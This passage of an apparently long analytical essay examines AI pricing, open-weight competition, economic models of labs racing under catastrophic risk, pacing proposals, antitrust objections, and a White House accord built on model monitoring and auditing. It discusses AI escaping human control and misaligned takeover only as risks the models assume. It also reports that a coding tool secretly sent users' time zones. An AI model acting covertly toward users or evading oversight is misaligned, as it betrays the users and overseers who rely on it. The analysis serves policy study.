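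Suppose the leader's model does a job that is worth $50 to a customer. A rival's model does it slightly worse, so that result is worth $46. Each developer spends $5 on compute to do the job. The rival would accept any price above $5 rather than lose the sale, and at $5 the customer would come out $41 ahead. The leader has to offer at least as good a deal. If v is the value of the leader's work, w the value of the rival's and c the cost of the compute, the leader's highest price is

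p = c + (v − w) = 5 + (50 − 46) = $9.

The leader earns $4 and the customer keeps $41. Without a rival, the leader could charge up to $50 and earn $45. With a rival, its profit depends on how much better its model is than the next one, however valuable the job is.

AI prices fell in 2026, as this reasoning predicts. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model writes, and in August Anthropic made a temporary launch price permanent (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026). The Chinese state broadcaster's finance channel reported that in the same month OpenAI cut another model's price by more than 20% and Google launched a model at half its predecessor's price (央视财经, *多家美企密集宣布：降价*, 2026). In September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship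 models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026).

A new capability also stays expensive only briefly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. The cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest at the start, by 66% a quarter, so a customer who waited six months would pay about 12% of the original price. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may charge a premium until competition and better technology remove it.

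Their data can't separate those two causes. If running costs fall as fast as prices, a developer can keep the same percentage margin while customers pay less each month. Anthropic's third-quarter loss doesn't show its margin per answer either, because operating costs include research and training as well as serving customers.

The calculation also depends on the rival having spare chips. While compute is scarce, a developer that cuts its price may attract customers it can't serve, so it has less reason to cut. Part of the gain then goes to whoever owns the chips. *The Warring States Period* reports that SpaceX rented spare capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and to Alphabet for $920 million. A reader's comment on the essay puts the Alphabet price at about four times that of an ordinary long-term contract. Scarcity helped a trailing developer here, since SpaceX can spend the rent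 on training its next model. But it could equally enrich a few cloud and chip companies, leaving AI models cheap but the industry that supplies their compute concentrated.

People who expect concentration can accept the formula but dispute the size of v − w. A few points on an index may matter little for drafting emails but a great deal for designing a drug, where one mistake can waste years of work. Some customers evidently face a steep price for small differences in quality. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task in the Artificial Analysis tests, about eight times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored within four points of it. If automated research widens the gap in quality, the leader's margin grows too.

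### Free models as a limit on prices

Open-weight models would limit prices even if closed-model developers merged or ran out of money and stopped competing. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, and hosting companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI compete to offer the same models, which pushes prices towards the cost of running them. If an open-weight model's work is worth $30 in the example above, and hosting also costs $5, a leader with no closed rivals can charge at most 5 + (50 − 30) = $25.

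This weakens the comparison with digital platforms, which could raise prices after their competitors gave up. Nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of companies have already downloaded. *This is why we can't have nice things*, a 2026 essay on AI companies' business models, argues that new challengers can also appear with little warning. In 2023 its author had expected AI to follow cloud computing, where a few companies dominate because data centres take years to build. But "an AI model is a file", and a competitor can develop one quietly and post it overnight. The essay compares a frontier model to a big-budget film that earns most of its money in its first month.

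Copying makes the comparison stronger. Training on a rival model's answers, known as distillation, costs far less than discovering the same abilities independently.

Developers can respond by tying a model to a popular app or by making their products hard to replace. So far customers have resisted at least some of these attempts. When Anthropic tried to remove its Fable model from flat-rate plans for Claude Code, its programming tool, users complained and looked at OpenAI's competing tool, and Anthropic changed its mind. Developers can also obstruct copying. *The Warring States Period* reports that Claude Code secretly transmitted users' time zones, mainly to stop Chinese developers from distilling the model.

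How much open models limit prices depends on how good the best one is, and by October the limit had become loose for difficult work. The best model with released weights was 26 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. It scored 13% on a test of scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. The index's previous version had put the best open-weight model just 3 points behind, and the new version puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind. Some of that change may come from the tests, since Artificial Analysis had replaced several and moved most of the index to private questions. These scores don't measure how many months behind open models are, which matters for whether a compute lead grows.

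The economist Alex Tabarrok gives another reason for doubt, writing that the threat from open models "is not as large as it appears" because closed models also get cheaper at any given level of performance (Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). His argument bears more on how many customers open models will win than on how far they hold prices down, since customers can benefit from a cheap alternative without using it. Woolf reproduces an OpenAI chart suggesting that, without its 80% price cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the price than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro.

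### American companies on Chinese models

Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 a joint report by the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China found that firms from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool.

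*US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything. An index of concentration based on model sales would therefore leave out this use and make the market look more concentrated than it is.

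Three companies that the committees selected can't show how common the practice is across the economy. The chairs, whose concern was national security, read the same facts as a warning that cheap models will create dependence on China, much as cheap Huawei equipment did in American phone networks. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, so even a free model can lock a customer in.

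Open models will also only keep limiting prices if someone keeps paying for new ones. According to the House report, Chinese developers lose a lot of money and rely on state funds and subsidised compute. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The report also accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. If American developers stop this, copying may slow. Companies could keep the models they already have, but these would limit prices less each year as closed models improve. The chairs want American developers to supply downloadable models instead, which would preserve the limit on prices if someone can fund them.

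### Most of the work is outside research

Cheap access matters more if most of AI's value comes from ordinary work. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from early 2025, Epoch AI argues that it does. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Epoch AI attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and development and a similar amount to public research. Together they explain

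(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.9 ≈ 21%

of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

Increasing labour by 1% raises output by about 0.6%, which Epoch AI puts at roughly five times the effect of a similar increase in research. American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A company that wants to earn the most from AI should therefore sell it to offices, shops and factories. Research is even less attractive as a business because much of its benefit goes to other firms, which use the discoveries without paying for them.

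Epoch AI also expects automation to reach much of the workforce before it fully takes over research, because an AI system that could do everything researchers do could also do most other jobs. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for six. The others involve work such as handling samples, operating equipment and planning long studies.

The gains would spread because AI would create value in many places. A bank and a hospital would each adapt the technology to its own work, using buildings, equipment and customer relationships that the developer doesn't own. With several AI suppliers to choose from, they could keep much of what they saved, or pass it on to their own customers if they faced competition.

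Broad use doesn't guarantee broadly shared gains, though. As with Forethought's German factory, the argument depends on suppliers competing on price. Research may also matter more to a firm's position than to national output, because a discovery that adds little to total growth can still let one developer take its rivals' customers.

AI research is also a poor match for Epoch AI's medical example, since most of it happens on computers, and Anthropic is already automating it quickly. Epoch AI treats this case separately and thinks the need for experiments, and so for compute, would probably prevent a runaway software feedback loop. If that is wrong, one developer could pull ahead before most of the economy had adopted its products.

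Customers also need access to the best models, and recent experience is mixed. *The Warring States Period* describes how Anthropic launched its Fable models, lost permission to offer them after a ban and later relaunched them, which taught customers that they could lose access with little notice. Anthropic also judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. According to the House report, an open-weight model from Zhipu was about as good at building software attacks five months later. The ecosystem argument predicts that a developer will sell access to its best model because keeping it private means giving up revenue. The developer has less reason to sell if it can earn more by using the model to improve its successor, or if it can use the model to enter other industries directly.

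### How long dominance lasts

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as "creative destruction", in which new products and firms keep replacing old ones. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) applies the idea to AI in *AI and the Economy*. He argues that companies that once looked unbeatable lost their markets to new technologies, and that AI gives newcomers cheap access to abilities that only large organisations used to have. He cites a newspaper report that Medvi, an online health company with two employees, was on track for $1.8 billion in annual revenue.

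Zeytoon-Nejad calls Medvi exceptional, and he thinks AI also strengthens incumbents through economies of scale and data. Whether markets become more or less concentrated depends on which effect is larger, and he doesn't estimate either. He says dominance is "rarely permanent", but it could still last decades, long enough for a company to earn monopoly profits and buy into other markets.

Schumpeter's process works when a newcomer finds something that the incumbent missed or had reason to ignore. An incumbent with the best automated researchers might find the next important idea first, and unlike human inventors, its AI systems can't leave to start a competing company. The lead in AI has passed rapidly between companies so far, which is evidence against permanent dominance, but this happened while people still chose most of the research and could take what they knew to another employer.

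## The case that fewer developers or agreed limits would be safer, and the antitrust objection

Competition keeps prices low but also gives every developer a reason to hurry. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control, are more concerned about this haste than about prices. They would prefer fewer developers, or a limit on development speed that applies to all of them. Both remedies restrict competition, and critics suspect that some large developers favor them for that reason.

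Three economic models published in 2026 make the safety argument precise. Each assumes some danger of catastrophe and derives how profit-seeking firms would respond, so none of them is evidence about how dangerous AI is.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each want to be the first to build AGI. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which delays it but makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives.

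A firm with no rivals can be careful because it will reach AGI first whatever it does. Once it has rivals, each chip it moves from safety to speed also improves its chance of reaching AGI before them. Dividing a fixed pool of chips and researchers among more firms therefore shifts the pool towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it they expect to lose, yet they keep racing. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner earns $100 billion, and a catastrophe costs every firm the $60 billion that its existing business is worth. With two equal firms and a 20% chance of catastrophe, each firm expects

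0.8 × (100 / 2) − 0.2 × 60 = 40 − 12 = +$28 billion.

With five firms, each more reckless, the chance of catastrophe might be 40%. Each firm then expects

0.6 × (100 / 5) − 0.4 × 60 = 12 − 24 = −$12 billion.

A firm that drops out does even worse. The other four keep going, and if the risk of catastrophe falls only to 38%, the firm that left expects to lose 0.38 × 60 = $22.8 billion with no chance of the prize. In an account of the research from the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda said that firms race "because other firms are racing" and that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

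*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. It treats AGI as an investment that a firm can make now or later, and finds a "suicide region" where competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. Its preferred remedy is to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause, without changing the number of firms. If the rules were well designed, the prospect of paying would deter developers from deploying unsafe systems.

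Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that several changes can improve outcomes in some circumstances: mergers or other consolidation, a cautious public project that competes with the private firms, or a way for firms to make binding promises. Restricting compute is risky because, although more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, they can also make it safer in a market with few firms, where each has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

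That is a direct argument for concentration, but only among the companies the model describes, which are those trying to be first. More companies could host open-weight models or adapt a frontier model for hospitals without adding anyone to the race. The argument also depends on the prize for being first being large. People who expect the economy to stay spread out believe that rivals will catch up within months and customers will switch easily. If they are right, being first is worth less and firms have less reason to cut corners.

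### What three racing labs cost each other

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. Each lab divides its compute among three uses:

i + x + s = 1,

where i is the share that serves customers, x the share for research that makes models more capable, and s the share for safety research. In the baseline, racing labs put 45% into customers, 50% into capability research and 5% into safety.

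Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between those points the takeoff period. Capability grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months whatever the lab decides. The term φ(F) represents the software feedback loop, which makes research ten times as productive over the takeoff period. Gan sets ε at one half, so a lab that quadruples its research compute only doubles its speed. This is more cautious than Cotra's formula, under which a fully automated developer with four times the compute moves four times as fast.

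With these values, and a takeoff period of 18 months when half of all compute goes to capability research, the length of the period T in months follows from the research share:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

A lab that halves its research share to 25% takes 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because its stock of chips keeps growing during that time.

Every month of the takeoff period carries some danger, which Gan calls the hazard. It rises with capability, and rises further when capability is changing quickly, because nobody yet knows how the newest model behaves. A year of safety research at the normal rate lowers the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Going slowly also adds danger, since labs spend more months with dangerous models at each stage. Under Gan's assumptions, the benefit of the extra safety knowledge usually outweighs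 this added danger, but if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure.

Two forces make each lab go faster than the labs would jointly prefer, one of which Gan calls the hazard externality. Suppose three labs are each worth $1 trillion, a catastrophe at any of them would destroy all three, and one lab can finish a month earlier by adding one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Speeding up adds $30 billion to the industry's expected loss, but the lab that does it counts only its own $10 billion.

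The other force is the contest for a commercial prize, such as market leadership. In the baseline, the prize is half of everything the labs stand to own, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by two and a half. A lab with a year's lead over both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Any gain for one lab here is a loss for the others, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the extra speed.

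Gan combines the two forces into a hurdle that says how much safety a lab must gain before it accepts another month of delay. Let N be the number of labs, δ the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ the value of a month's head start in the contest, and π the prize's share of the total stakes. A racing lab accepts the delay only if it lowers the total hazard over the takeoff period by at least

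Nδ + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

Labs that decided together would accept the delay for a reduction of δ, or 0.0025, which is 33 times smaller. (A total hazard of H corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^−H, so a total of 1.39 gives 75%.)

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
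| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Restraint by a single lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share alone, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful, since in their model a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the businesses they already own, and by speeding up if it is small.

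### How much rests on the inputs

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Gan also assumed the 50% research share and then set the strength of the contest to produce it. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for a prize to make labs race that fast. It can't show that real labs do race that fast, or that a prize drives them.

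Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe for racing labs, the probability that one group of forecasters gave for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. A common rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of about 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points in the 75% baseline. The contest accounts for 44% of the extra risk, down from 65% in the baseline. Both shares are averages of two calculations, one removing the contest before the hazard externality and the other removing it after, because the two forces multiply each other and the order affects the result.

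If the probability of catastrophe is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest makes 50% research the labs' best choice. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates between 5% and 10%. Those surveys don't assume a fast takeoff, so Gan expects the right probability for the model to be higher, but a reader who accepts the survey figures has little reason to accept the calibration. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months.

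In the 69-month result, the labs spend 0.06% of compute on capability research, which is close to stopping. They choose this partly because, in the model, they earn nothing from customers along the way and face no foreign competitor. The rule also serves only the labs' joint interest. It doesn't account for patients who would have to wait four more years for a drug that better AI might discover, or for deaths outside the industry. The 12-month version is closer to what a government might adopt, and it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 47%.

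Gan's comparison of two, three and four labs supports the case for fewer developers, but it doesn't describe a merger. Gan gives every lab its own chips, so the two-lab industry has a third fewer chips than the three-lab one, while a merged company would keep both partners' chips and could move faster with them. The fixed pool in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors fits a merger better. Under both approaches, more rivals mean more total danger in the cases calculated. But Gan finds that if each added lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, even while total risk rises.

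### A race with no secrets

In Gan's model, labs would stop racing if each published all its capability discoveries immediately, because they would all work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. The hazard externality would also disappear, because a lab that sped up would change every lab's arrival date and danger together, and so would weigh the two in the same proportion as the industry does. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule.

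This is the only remedy in the three models that would also lower prices, because labs that shared everything would have equally good AI systems. But Gan's result still assumes that one lab wins a large commercial prize, as if by lottery, and it isn't clear what that prize would be if no lab had a better product to sell.

Actual sharing also falls short of the ideal. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up that research. The model also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign developers. Leading developers keep the weights of their best models closed and are far from this kind of openness.

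### When two firms slow down on their own

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and examines when they would slow to a safe pace without government involvement.

Each firm chooses how fast to increase its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may rise the further the firm is above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at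 a smaller rate β.

If both firms race, their profits grow faster than if both keep to the safety threshold, and the difference in growth is (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that races while its rival holds back gains more, because it also takes business from the rival. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make racing exactly as unattractive as the real, changing risk does. They then prove that there are three possibilities:

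- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no lasting restraint is possible when they start level at the threshold.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable. Each firm does best by copying what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and permanent racing is not. A firm gains by slowing down at least briefly, even against a rival that never does.

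With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, so the firms could end up either racing or slowing down. A leader whose rival is committed to racing does only about 1.5% better by racing too. If the leader believed that its rival would stop after catching up, it would slow down.

In the middle case, a government could get racing firms to slow down by giving each a credible reason to believe that the others will too. It wouldn't need to enforce the slowdown permanently. Cooperation is easier when the danger is greater, because each firm then has a stronger selfish reason to hold back. Faster safety progress and more patient owners also help. Cooperation is harder if the leader is already far beyond the safety threshold, since it would have to pause for a long time while still exposed to the risk.

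Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival sees only what a firm could do some time ago. If this delay is L months, a firm that secretly returns to full speed builds a lead worth L × (1 − g) months of full-speed work before anyone notices. With a delay of six months and g at 0.5, the lead is three months. The rival can then start racing, but cannot undo the lead. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the danger is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay is shorter than some limit. If the danger is high enough, the firms hold back however long the delay is, and if the danger is too low, they race even when the delay is very short.

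An outside evaluator with access to a developer's internal models would shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example. The evaluator would need to be able to tell competitors what it finds, because a confidential review would not reassure them.

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold, while Fudenberg and Koh show that it sometimes can. They disagree mainly because the labs in Gan's model can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. The industry probably falls between the two models. Developers respond to each other, often within weeks, but there are more than two of them, and no one can measure where the safety threshold is.

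### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

The argument spread beyond academic journals in the summer of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to adopt pacing. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX all publicly agreed the same day.

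American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and an agreement to develop a product more slowly looks like one. Amodei acknowledged the problem and wrote that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

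A legal case for some kind of antitrust exemption predates Amodei's essay. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust investigation may stop developers from testing models together, sharing information about dangers or pooling resources, even when this would plainly do good. Five days after the essay, Gold (2026) revealed in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had earlier that year secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. In mid-September the exemption was still pending in Congress.

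The strength of the antitrust objection depends largely on what an exemption would cover. Developers that warn each other about a method for stealing model weights do little harm to customers, but an agreement to delay their next models deprives customers of products they would otherwise have had. Agreed limits on speed are the part of pacing that most resembles a cartel, but in Gan's model they also do the most for safety, reducing the danger far more than extra safety work does.

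### The objection that restraint protects incumbents

The Trump administration reacted with suspicion. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, but Godoy reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He argued that regulation would create barriers to entry that protect established firms, and that the exemption would make this worse. Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

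The administration's most quoted answer was that the companies were "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Investors use "moat" to mean anything that protects a profitable business from competitors. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

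Critics with very different politics make similar arguments. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow, a longtime opponent of technology monopolies, and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz among those who warn that intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits above what competition would allow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks until the federal government leads. In July, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) had already complained that Amodei's warnings "conveniently" crush his competition.

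Pacing could protect a leader in several ways. Rules often have fixed costs. A $50 million safety audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $500 million. A leader that no longer fears being overtaken can also spend less on research and keep the savings. And executives who meet to discuss development schedules learn about their rivals' plans, which would help them avoid competing on price or release dates.

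Smaller companies have some reason to distrust rules that large ones help to write, and a newcomer can't plan to comply with rules it hasn't seen. In August 2026, a White House meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government kept the details private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it.

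Whether pacing favours incumbents depends on its form. A ceiling on capability holds back the leader and lets the others catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, the leader waits at the safety threshold while the follower keeps racing until they are level. A rule that every lab spends the same small share of its compute on research preserves the existing order, because the lab with the most chips still does the most research. A licence that only established companies can afford could shut newcomers out altogether. The critics' objection therefore applies most to licences and least to a ceiling, and a developer that sincerely wanted safety could answer much of it by supporting limits that bind the leader first.

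A company's motives for supporting industry-wide rules are harder to judge. Bueno de Mesquita points out in the Harris account that a company may want such rules for selfish reasons other than shutting out rivals, because the rules relieve the pressure to neglect safety in order to keep up. That company would warn about the danger, invest billions in speed and ask the government to slow everyone down, as several AI leaders have done. But a company that wanted to protect its lead could say and do the same things. The details of the rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its warnings.

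### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in northern California. The subscribers say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which makes the subscriptions less valuable. They want the court to let them represent paying subscribers across the country. The companies did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment.

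The plaintiffs rely mainly on public evidence, namely the essay and the replies that rival executives posted the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also trace the coordination back to the July letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They object to competitors who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

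This position directly challenges the economic models, in which slowing down alone is the least effective option. The plaintiffs reply that a competitive market produces responsibility as well as progress. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. A court that agreed with them would leave the pace of development to legislation or to each developer's judgement.

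The case faces at least two difficulties. First, several executives praising a proposal on the same day may not amount to an agreement. None of them announced a speed, a date or a penalty, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models that same month. Second, subscribers may not be worse off. In Gan's model, labs under a common rule move compute from research to customers, so subscribers could get more use of today's models but wait longer for better ones. Gan warns that the model has no prices, so it can't show which effect is larger.

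American law does leave some room for cooperation between competitors. Courts condemn price-fixing agreements outright, but under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act they judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan thinks the model supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on price or output, but says it doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. Agreements on research speed are hard to classify because the research leads to the products the companies sell.

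### The White House Accord

Later in September the administration chose a voluntary arrangement. On the 29th, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Gan describes its terms, under which each company sets up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
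- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that the four layers will later become law. It does not address how fast anyone develops AI, but a law firm that Gan cites says the regular meetings may still raise antitrust concerns. Five of the six signatories compete to develop frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells chips to the industry.

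The companies avoided the most obvious conflict with antitrust law by leaving out speed. But speed matters most in Gan's model, and without a limit on it, each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits might persuade labs to put more compute into safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in the 75% case would fall to 53.6%. It would fall further if labs didn't respond to the lower danger by speeding up and putting all their remaining compute into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would fall to 4.1%.

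Gan's model can't show how well the auditors will do their work, and in it they can affect the race only through safety spending. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that auditors who see a developer's unreleased AI models could also affect the race by telling rivals whether the developer is still holding back. In the middle range of danger, that information can be enough to keep both sides from racing. But the accord does not require companies to publish what their auditors find.

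## Does a lead in compute grow once AI does the research?

Gan's labs race because a head start makes a lab more likely to win. A head start matters much more if the leader keeps pulling away than if rivals catch up within months. Once AI systems do the research, whether the lead grows depends on how fast discoveries get harder to make, how much compute it takes to test them, and how quickly other developers learn about them.

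### Two developers with equal software

Chan and colleagues describe fully automated research with an equation that economists use for innovation in general. Write A for a developer's software level, meaning how much its AI systems get out of each chip, and K for its compute, which stays fixed. The number of AI researchers it can run is then proportional to AK, and its software improves at the rate

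growth rate of A = c × (AK)^λ × A^(−β).

The constant c sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because some duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder discoveries become as the software improves.

Better software therefore adds researchers, which speeds growth up, and uses up the easiest discoveries, which slows it down. The returns to research effort compare the two effects:

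r = λ/β.

In the long run, doubling research effort multiplies the software level by 2^r, which is about 1.4 when r is 0.5 and 2.3 when r is 1.2.

As an illustration, take two developers that start with equal software and learn nothing from each other, one with twice the compute of the other. With λ at 0.5, the leader starts out improving 1.4 times as fast. If r is below 1, the ratio of the leader's software to the follower's eventually settles at

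2^(r/(1 − r)).

If r is 1 or more, the ratio grows without limit.

| r | Software ratio when the follower's software is twice as good as at the start | Ratio when it is 100 times as good | Eventual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.31 | 3.8 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 6.7 | No limit |
| 1.25 | 1.35 | 16 | No limit |

The ratios in the four cases eventually differ enormously, but they are almost the same until the follower's software has doubled once. We could therefore learn little about r from the size of the lead in the early years of automation.

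Above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, as in Forethought's equation for whole economies. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, the follower's has risen only 2.75-fold, and the leader is moving about five times as fast as the follower.

The equation assumes that an improvement helps with research the moment someone finds it, but a developer first has to build it into a model, test the model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that progress can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of this development cycle shrinks towards zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related limit. Suppose that each improvement leads to 1.5 times as much further improvement one cycle later, and that a cycle takes three months. The gains then grow by at most 50% every three months, however many chips the developer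 has. Once a leader reaches that limit, more compute helps it accelerate only by shortening the cycle.

### A constant lag can hide a widening gap

Now suppose the follower copies the leader's software, always six months behind. The lag is constant, but the leader's advantage depends on how much its software improves in six months. If the leader's software doubles every T months, the ratio of its software to the follower's is 2^(6/T).

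| Time in which the leader's software doubles | Leader's software relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

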